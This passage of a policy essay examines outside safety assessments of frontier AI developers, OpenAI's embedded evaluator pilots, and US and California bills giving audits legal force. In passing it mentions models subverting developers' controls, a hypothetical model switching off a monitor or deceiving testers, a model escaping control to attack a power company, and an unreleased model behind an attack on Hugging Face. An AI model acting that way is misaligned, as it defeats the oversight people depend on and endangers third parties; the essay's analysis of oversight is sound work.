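The four arrangements differ a lot. Apollo's comes closest to an audit in the strict sense, because it checks four claims that could be false: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Six people are to spend four months on this, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

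METR can examine only one training run, but within it METR sets its own priorities and can design its own experiments. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test the company's monitoring again, after a similar exercise earlier in the autumn. The new test would address whether OpenAI's safeguards work, a question the company excluded from METR's August investigation.

Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He is probably right, so Goodfire can tell the public little about whether OpenAI is safe. But it may be the most likely of the four to get a model changed, because its findings go directly to the people who train the model and, like the facial analysis audits, help the company improve its product.

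### What the assessors can publish

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The terms are stricter for anything that employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was off for a week in October. Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent proof, such as a log, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. Without either, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI refused to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions. The rule is reasonable because such remarks can be wrong, but OpenAI controls most of the records that could prove them right.

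Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks on site, starting in early December. They take no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs, and OpenAI must approve each of them beforehand. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text first and can request redactions. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also get the unredacted report.

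By far the most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose it found that a released model deceived its testers in 2% of trials and an internal model did so in 20%. The committee would see both figures, but the public would see only the first, which would make OpenAI's models look much safer than they were. An unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and METR was able to describe that model's behavior in August. OpenAI's planned program is therefore less open on this point than the investigation it hurriedly arranged after the attack.

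Both organizations have kept the right to tell the public about the limits of their work. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined. Disclosing refusals lets readers give less weight to a reassuring report if the assessor was never allowed to look in the obvious places. It also embarrasses a company that refuses too much, which may be why the dispute between Apollo and OpenAI became public so soon.

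### How far this is from employee-like access

Mowshowitz welcomes the program and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to. But he argues that the program clearly falls short of what Altman promised on September 12, and that OpenAI appears to be retreating to the weaker of its two commitments by citing the accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that the access falls short, calling it "not comparable" to that of an employee.

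Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be really allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.

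The last rule matters most. Boeing's delegates and Andersen's in-house critic knew about the problems, and a useful outside check would have reached people like them. An OpenAI employee who is worried about a model but is not on the list cannot speak in confidence to Apollo's team about it, because OpenAI would know about the conversation before it began.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can use a process to have OpenAI confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said it was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. This defense has some merit, because advanced models are attractive to thieves and a company has reason to be cautious in its first weeks with people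 it did not hire. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access. But security doesn't explain why an assessor who already has access to unreleased models shouldn't speak privately with the engineers who built them.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, his counterpart at OpenAI, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He also accused Meinke of trying to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

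OpenAI's own announcement supports Apollo. In it, OpenAI promised access to selected "models" and "training checkpoints", both plural, as well as monitoring systems and flagged behavior, all for the first stage of the work. The word "selected" leaves the choice to OpenAI, and Chen's reference to "initial access" suggests that more may follow. But if Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could not do the job that OpenAI announced. Records from one part of one model's training might help with the first of the four claims, but they would reveal almost nothing about the third, whether models have attempted subversion while staff were using them. Nightingale also concluded that the access was too limited to assess the claims, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the original terms did not meet its standard for a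 credible embedded evaluation.

### Outside work at Anthropic

Anthropic made the first and most detailed pledge, and outsiders have since examined the company. In November, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic is using AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR reported that the assessment raised concerns about how close the top companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

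METR's assessment is evidence that Anthropic lets outsiders study a sensitive subject and publish an uncomfortable answer, but it does not establish that evaluators have the desks, badges and broad access that Amodei promised. The people who were worried by the findings turned to lawmakers because METR had no power to make Anthropic act on them.

### Who counts as independent

The accord's signatories can choose almost anyone as their auditor. Avani Desai complained in Fortune that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm to check controls the firm itself had helped design, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Customers could then mistake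 a favorable report for a general endorsement.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of assessment, and the remedies she suggests, such as minimum qualifications and accreditation, would bring business to firms like hers. Her criticism is still correct, and OpenAI's program illustrates it. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Such a company might still do excellent work, but the accord has no rule on whether it could serve as OpenAI's outside auditor.

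Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing testing groups too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophes from AI. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

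METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. This is a reasonable answer about August, but it does not cover METR's new work at OpenAI, which began when Christiano was already on the board. METR should keep that investigator off the new assessment or explain publicly why it has not.

The two complaints also imply opposite biases. A friend of the company might go easy on it, while someone convinced that AI threatens humanity might exaggerate what they find. Neither complaint includes evidence that METR changed a finding, and METR has been hard on both companies in its published reports. Defenders add that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at AI companies are well suited to testing their models.

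The alternatives have problems too. Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would end any suspicion that reviewers were too friendly with the company but require competitors to share their secrets. Consultancies such as Booz Allen already test AI systems for clients and have no particular attachment to the AI safety movement, but they depend on those clients for their income. Desai thinks a good assessment needs both people who understand how models behave and people trained to check a company's controls and evidence. That seems right, and it would make the jobs easier to separate. Model specialists could run the tests, and an accredited firm could check whether the specialists were independent and whether the company had fixed the problems they found.

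### What happens after a bad finding

Suppose that in February, Apollo discovers that a model OpenAI's staff were using tried to switch off a monitor. Apollo tells its contacts at OpenAI, which gets some time to respond before the report comes out. Under the accord, OpenAI's internal safety team should address the risk, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the response. The company might fix the monitor, retrain the model or decide the incident was too minor to matter. If Apollo disagrees, it can say so publicly.

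The new arrangements include parts of three of Bogen's four requirements. There are *channels for reporting failed checks* to the board and partly to the public, but none to a regulator. The accord makes a rough *allocation of responsibilities* inside each company, but nobody outside has the job of checking a repair. Companies have promised minimum *standards*, but they will write these themselves and might not specify what test result counts as failing.

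The fourth, *mandatory fixes*, is missing. The closest provision is a promise that internal teams will address the risks they learn about, but a company that breaks this promise faces no penalty under the accord. The administration seems content with that. Before the accord, a White House official told Curi that companies that consider the situation dire "have every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". This is true, but their competitors may not slow down with them.

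In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warned that embedding "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on decisions about frontier models. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI and signed the Forum's letter, told Curi that transparency based only on the companies' goodwill was not enough.

An early test may come after Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January, when the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, including whatever Transluce found in the internal models. If the results are bad, the committee will have better evidence than any outsider and be well placed to press for changes. But Transluce's published terms do not require the committee to act on the report or to tell the public what it decides.

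## Bills that would give outside assessments legal force

Three proposals in Congress would give outside assessments the legal force that the White House accord lacks: the FRONTIER Act (in two versions), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law yet, and any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

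According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the proposals share a basic design in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. The proposals differ in what must happen after a bad finding before the government can block a model.

To compare them, suppose a large developer plans to release a model in three weeks. An assessor finds that the model can take over a power company's control network without human help, and that the safeguard meant to block such requests often fails.

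### The finding under the July FRONTIER Act

Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version on July 23 with two more sponsors from each party. It went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

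The text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), provides for two kinds of outside check:

- **A yearly compliance audit.** The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework. This applies to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million over three years.
- **A continuing assessment of whether the framework is good enough.** A licensed independent verification organization (IVO) does this. It applies only above $10 billion in AI spending and $5 billion in revenue over the same period.

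The second check is more demanding, because a company can fully comply with a bad framework. It also covers models that a developer uses only internally, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The IVO is entitled to access unredacted records, systems and staff, and must state in its report any material limit on that access. These terms would have put Apollo in a much stronger position in its dispute with OpenAI.

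If the developer in the example is big enough to need an IVO, the finding takes this route:

1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do about the recommended corrections.
3. Within another 7 days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
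4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the key findings and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary. By the same deadline, it publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Nothing in this timetable delays the release. The developer could put the model on sale on day 21, nine days before its answer to the regulator is due. The Under Secretary would have known about the fault since the first day, but under the bill only the Secretary of Commerce could stop the release, and only in an emergency.

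### Whether the developer must fix the fault

The July text does not explicitly require a developer to carry out the corrections its IVO recommends. It requires the developer to describe what it intends to do, and the penalty of up to $1 million a day applies to developers that fail to hire an IVO, refuse access, miss a report or misrepresent something important. A developer that honestly described an inadequate correction might not be breaking any rule.

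Three other provisions push the developer towards a real repair. The developer must comply with its own framework, so if the framework commits it to fixing this kind of safeguard before release, failing to do so is a violation. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to check whether the corrections were made. And if the developer promises a repair and later abandons it, the IVO must report within seven days of determining that the promise is no longer accurate.

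The bill also requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This might be enough to make developers fix faults. But the phrase appears in a list of rules for licensing IVOs, so a developer could argue that it refers only to corrective action by the IVO. If the sponsors want developers to repair faults, they could settle the question by adding a sentence that says so.

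A $1 million penalty would hurt a developer just above the revenue threshold, which takes in about $4.6 million a day, but it would be only about 0.7% of daily revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, as could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports. Such an order might worry the larger company more than the fine.

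The IVO has a reason to report faults, because the Under Secretary must revoke its license if a model it verified turns out to fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. This is a harsher version of Gujarat's accuracy bonus. But the developer still chooses its IVO, an arrangement the Gujarat trial removed. The Under Secretary is supposed to write rules on conflicts of interest, but the bill does not say whether they must cover an IVO's hope of being hired again.

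The bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But under this bill, a negligent IVO would risk little besides its license.

### If the danger is imminent

A different procedure applies if the IVO decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and the IVO must then refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A catastrophic risk is a risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including cyberattacks. "Imminent" means "present or impending", so the risk of an attack on the power grid by a model three weeks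 from release could well qualify.

The Secretary can issue a provisional order that suspends the model's development, release or internal use. The developer normally gets a chance to repair the fault first, but the Secretary can skip that step if the danger is too imminent. The order lasts up to 45 days. During that time the developer can ask for a hearing inside the department, but it can ask a court to lift the order only on constitutional grounds. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding. The order must describe any repair that could remove the danger.

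Here the July bill does require a fix in practice, because the developer cannot use the model until the danger is gone. The order would normally also cover later models trained largely on the first one's outputs, so the developer could not get around it by retraining the model under a new name.

Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, which a very successful product might earn back. Willful violation could also bring up to ten years in prison, which executives are likely to take more seriously.

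The bill's weak point is that the Secretary can receive an IVO's warning and decide not to act without giving written reasons or notifying Congress. The bill does require written reasons for a final order and notice to Congress within three days of any emergency order. State attorneys general who had signed up would see the warning, but they could not issue an emergency order themselves.

### Trahan's revision, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

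Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. The revision keeps private IVOs and, according to Hashim and colleagues, sets no binding federal safety standards. The most important change is that it does not override stronger state laws. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers over transparency, outside audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risk. The other two proposals also leave stronger state laws in place.

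Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The bill relies on private IVOs rather than government testers. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies "one of the most promising suggestions" and wanted a law to require them.

In the example, the developer would have to persuade the regulator to approve a model that an assessor had just called dangerous. The regulator could withhold approval until the developer repaired the safeguard, without having to prove that a disaster was close. This would make the repair mandatory for any company that wanted to sell the model. But requiring approval before release would not by itself cover models that a developer uses only internally.

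The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used internally or released. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the bill in November and had released a full discussion draft by December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Under the draft, models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block one that seems unacceptably dangerous. In the example, government evaluators would find the fault, and the developer could not release the model until it met the standard.

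The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. For example, if a model escaped its developer's control and attacked a power company, the company could sue the developer. Violations of the Act would also bring civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

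| | FRONTIER, July version | FRONTIER, Trahan's revision | MONITOR | SAFE AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | Private IVO | Private IVO | Private IVO | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What can stop a release | An emergency order over an imminent catastrophic risk | A government power to block dangerous models | Lack of approval | Failure to meet a government standard, or a decision by the Commerce Secretary |
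| Stronger state laws on the same subjects | Largely barred | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sponsors' parties | Both | Democratic | Democratic | Both |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in another way, because it would let the government's AI testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or the resources that go into developing them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. An audit of a single model could not control the pace of development, because a developer might pass every test and still be developing models faster than anyone could check them.

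A coalition of advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders for mandatory, independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government instead of the companies. In their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they called these requirements a minimum. The SAFE AI draft meets that minimum. Trahan's revision doesn't, because it would make companies undergo assessments without setting binding federal standards for them to pass.

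### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act. So does Brundage's institute, AVERI, whose statement is among those collected in Capitol Releases' *What They’re Saying*.

The July version had clear advantages for a large developer. It would have replaced a growing number of state rules with one federal law and let each developer choose its own assessor. It would also have made the emergency order the only way the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim and colleagues say the Trump administration already, in effect, requires approval for advanced models. Under the July version, a developer facing that kind of pressure could have gone to court.

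OpenAI's support may still be sincere, and there is a good argument for the exclusive power. A published procedure with a hearing and a deadline is fairer than an informal demand from the White House, and harder to use against a company that has annoyed the president. But if the procedure turned out to be too slow or too narrow, the government would have no lawful alternative until Congress amended it.

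Anthropic circulated its own bill, and Politico published a leaked draft on October 16. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic had already promised to let evaluators in, so its draft shows that a company can welcome outside scrutiny and still resist giving anyone the power to act on it.

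### What California requires and what it leaves unchecked

California already regulates frontier developers under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report on its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send the office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

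SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check any of this. A developer must disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but it can legally use none. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

In the power grid example, an assessor working in California today would report to the developer and probably to nobody else. The developer would have to describe the results of its own risk assessment when it released the model, but the state could not delay the release. If the developer broke a promise in its framework and someone told the attorney general, he could sue.

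California can still decide much about how SB 53 works in practice. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and twelve colleagues (2026) argue that these choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. The July FRONTIER Act is an example, since its published frameworks, model reports and quarterly summaries of internal risks closely resemble California's.

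California may soon go further. In late November, Governor Gavin Newsom called for action on proposals for outside oversight and emergency shutdown. On December 7, state legislators introduced bills that would set safety standards, strengthen human oversight of AI, require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, and temporarily ban AI that improves itself, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

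A shutdown plan would be useful only if somebody tested it. OpenAI's slow response in July illustrated that how quickly a company notices it should shut down a model matters much more than how quickly it can then do so. A good test would start with an unannounced drill, in which an assessor stages a break-in and measures how long the company takes to detect it and stop the right model.

How much of this survives will depend on federal law. The July FRONTIER Act would probably have displaced much of SB 53, along with the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. It would have left general laws in place, so California could still have brought its public nuisance case against OpenAI, though a lawsuit of that kind comes after the damage is done.

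### A regulator on the model of FINRA

US stockbrokers partly police themselves, although Jacobs said when she released the SAFE AI outline that "no industry gets to police itself." They do so through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees. FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects them and punishes those who break the rules. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body for AI on the same model.

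FINRA can discipline its members because federal law requires almost every firm that buys and sells securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only general one. It can fine or suspend brokers, or bar them from the industry permanently. The SEC, a federal agency, supervises FINRA closely and must approve most of its rules. A member can appeal a penalty inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

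An AI body could copy the fees and inspections without any new law, but not the compulsory membership. If it told the developer in the example to hold back the model, the developer could resign and release it anyway. For the body's decisions to be binding, Congress would have to make membership a condition of developing or selling frontier models.

If Congress did that, the idea would have considerable merit. A body funded by fees could pay enough to compete with AI companies for engineers, which government agencies find very hard to do. It could also revise its technical standards faster than Congress can amend a law.

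Having too few members would be a serious difficulty. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single firm can dominate it, and customers of an expelled firm can easily move to another. If the six signatories of the White House accord formed a similar body and paid according to revenue, one or two of them might supply most of its budget. Suspending any member would also send business to the other five. Members would be tempted either to treat each other leniently, for fear of being suspended next, or to use the rules against a rival.

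FINRA's record partly supports the worry about capture. Bernard Madoff, who ran one of the largest frauds in history, held senior posts at FINRA's predecessor. Examiners visited his brokerage firm repeatedly and missed the fraud. The SEC missed it too, despite detailed tips, so the failure does not show that a government agency would have done better.

The courts may also limit how much power a private body can have. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private body overseeing AI could face the same limit in an emergency, when waiting for a review might mean acting too late. The July FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by letting private assessors warn of a danger and leaving the order to a government official.

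### Who controls the government's evaluators

The government's independence matters more if it makes the decision. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and a news report in November said its staff were reporting to the White House. The administration is entitled to direct most federal employees, and the report is not evidence that anyone changed a test result. But an evaluator has a conflict of interest if its superiors want good relations with a developer or have a quarrel with it, and that conflict is just as real as the one an auditor has when it hopes to be rehired.

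This is most serious for the SAFE AI Act, which would give CAISI more power than the other proposals. CAISI's evaluators would be financially independent of the company but close to the president. In the power grid example, the White House might want the model released quickly because it helps American companies compete with Chinese ones, or blocked because the developer had refused a government contract. Outsiders would struggle to tell either decision from an honest technical judgment unless they could read the test results.

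The July FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, since the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary and would alone decide on emergency orders, after consulting the Under Secretary. But the act's warnings would be harder to suppress, because a private IVO would write the report, state attorneys general could receive it, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days. If an official thought the developer had redacted too much, the Under Secretary would have to review the redactions.

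A law could combine the two approaches, with government evaluators doing some tests and private assessors repeating a sample of them. Whoever does the testing, Congress could require the Secretary to answer every warning of imminent danger in writing within a few days, with a copy to the committees that oversee the department. A Secretary could still ignore a good warning for political reasons, but would have to state the decision not to act in a signed response.

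### The case against compulsory assessment

Opponents of compulsory assessment can point to real costs, but the financial cost is their weakest argument. Even a $50 million assessment would cost only 0.5% of the $10 billion in AI spending that triggers the IVO requirement in the July FRONTIER Act. Small companies would not have to hire an IVO.

That threshold also partly addresses the complaint about regulatory moats, since the burden falls on the established companies. But the July text lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the rule will miss more developers as the technology gets cheaper. If cheaper training methods let a company build an equally dangerous model for $2 billion, that company would need only the yearly check on whether it had followed its own framework. It would be better to let the regulator adjust the thresholds in both directions.

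A stronger objection is that the standards are weak. Under the July bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $5 billion a year and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes, but at 1 in 100 the expected loss is $10 billion and it fails. No existing test can distinguish those probabilities for a frontier model, so honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions, and developers would have good reason to hire the more optimistic one. Each IVO would also propose its own benchmarks and methods in its license application. The Under Secretary would have to approve them, but IVOs might still end up checking paperwork, like the EU's first platform auditors. Still, as with the malware safeguard,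 uncertainty about the overall risk doesn't justify leaving a demonstrated failure unrepaired.

Delay is the strongest argument against the MONITOR Act in particular. When a developer needs approval before release, a slow regulator blocks safe models as well as dangerous ones. The model in the example might be very good at finding weaknesses in power networks before criminals do, and each month without it would leave those networks exposed. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the release goes ahead unless the Secretary steps in. The choice between these defaults should depend on which mistake would be worse. For most software, wrongly blocking a product does more harm than wrongly releasing one that its maker can withdraw. For a model that could disable a power grid, or whose weights anyone can download and keep, the approval requirement looks much more reasonable.

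The laws would also be slow to take effect. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for IVOs. The largest developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable IVO was licensed to hire one, and the first report could take another six months, or about two years in all even if licensing took no time. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. Both bills would make emergency powers available almost at once. Until the rest took effect, the Secretary could stop a dangerous model but would have no licensed assessor or new standard to help identify one.
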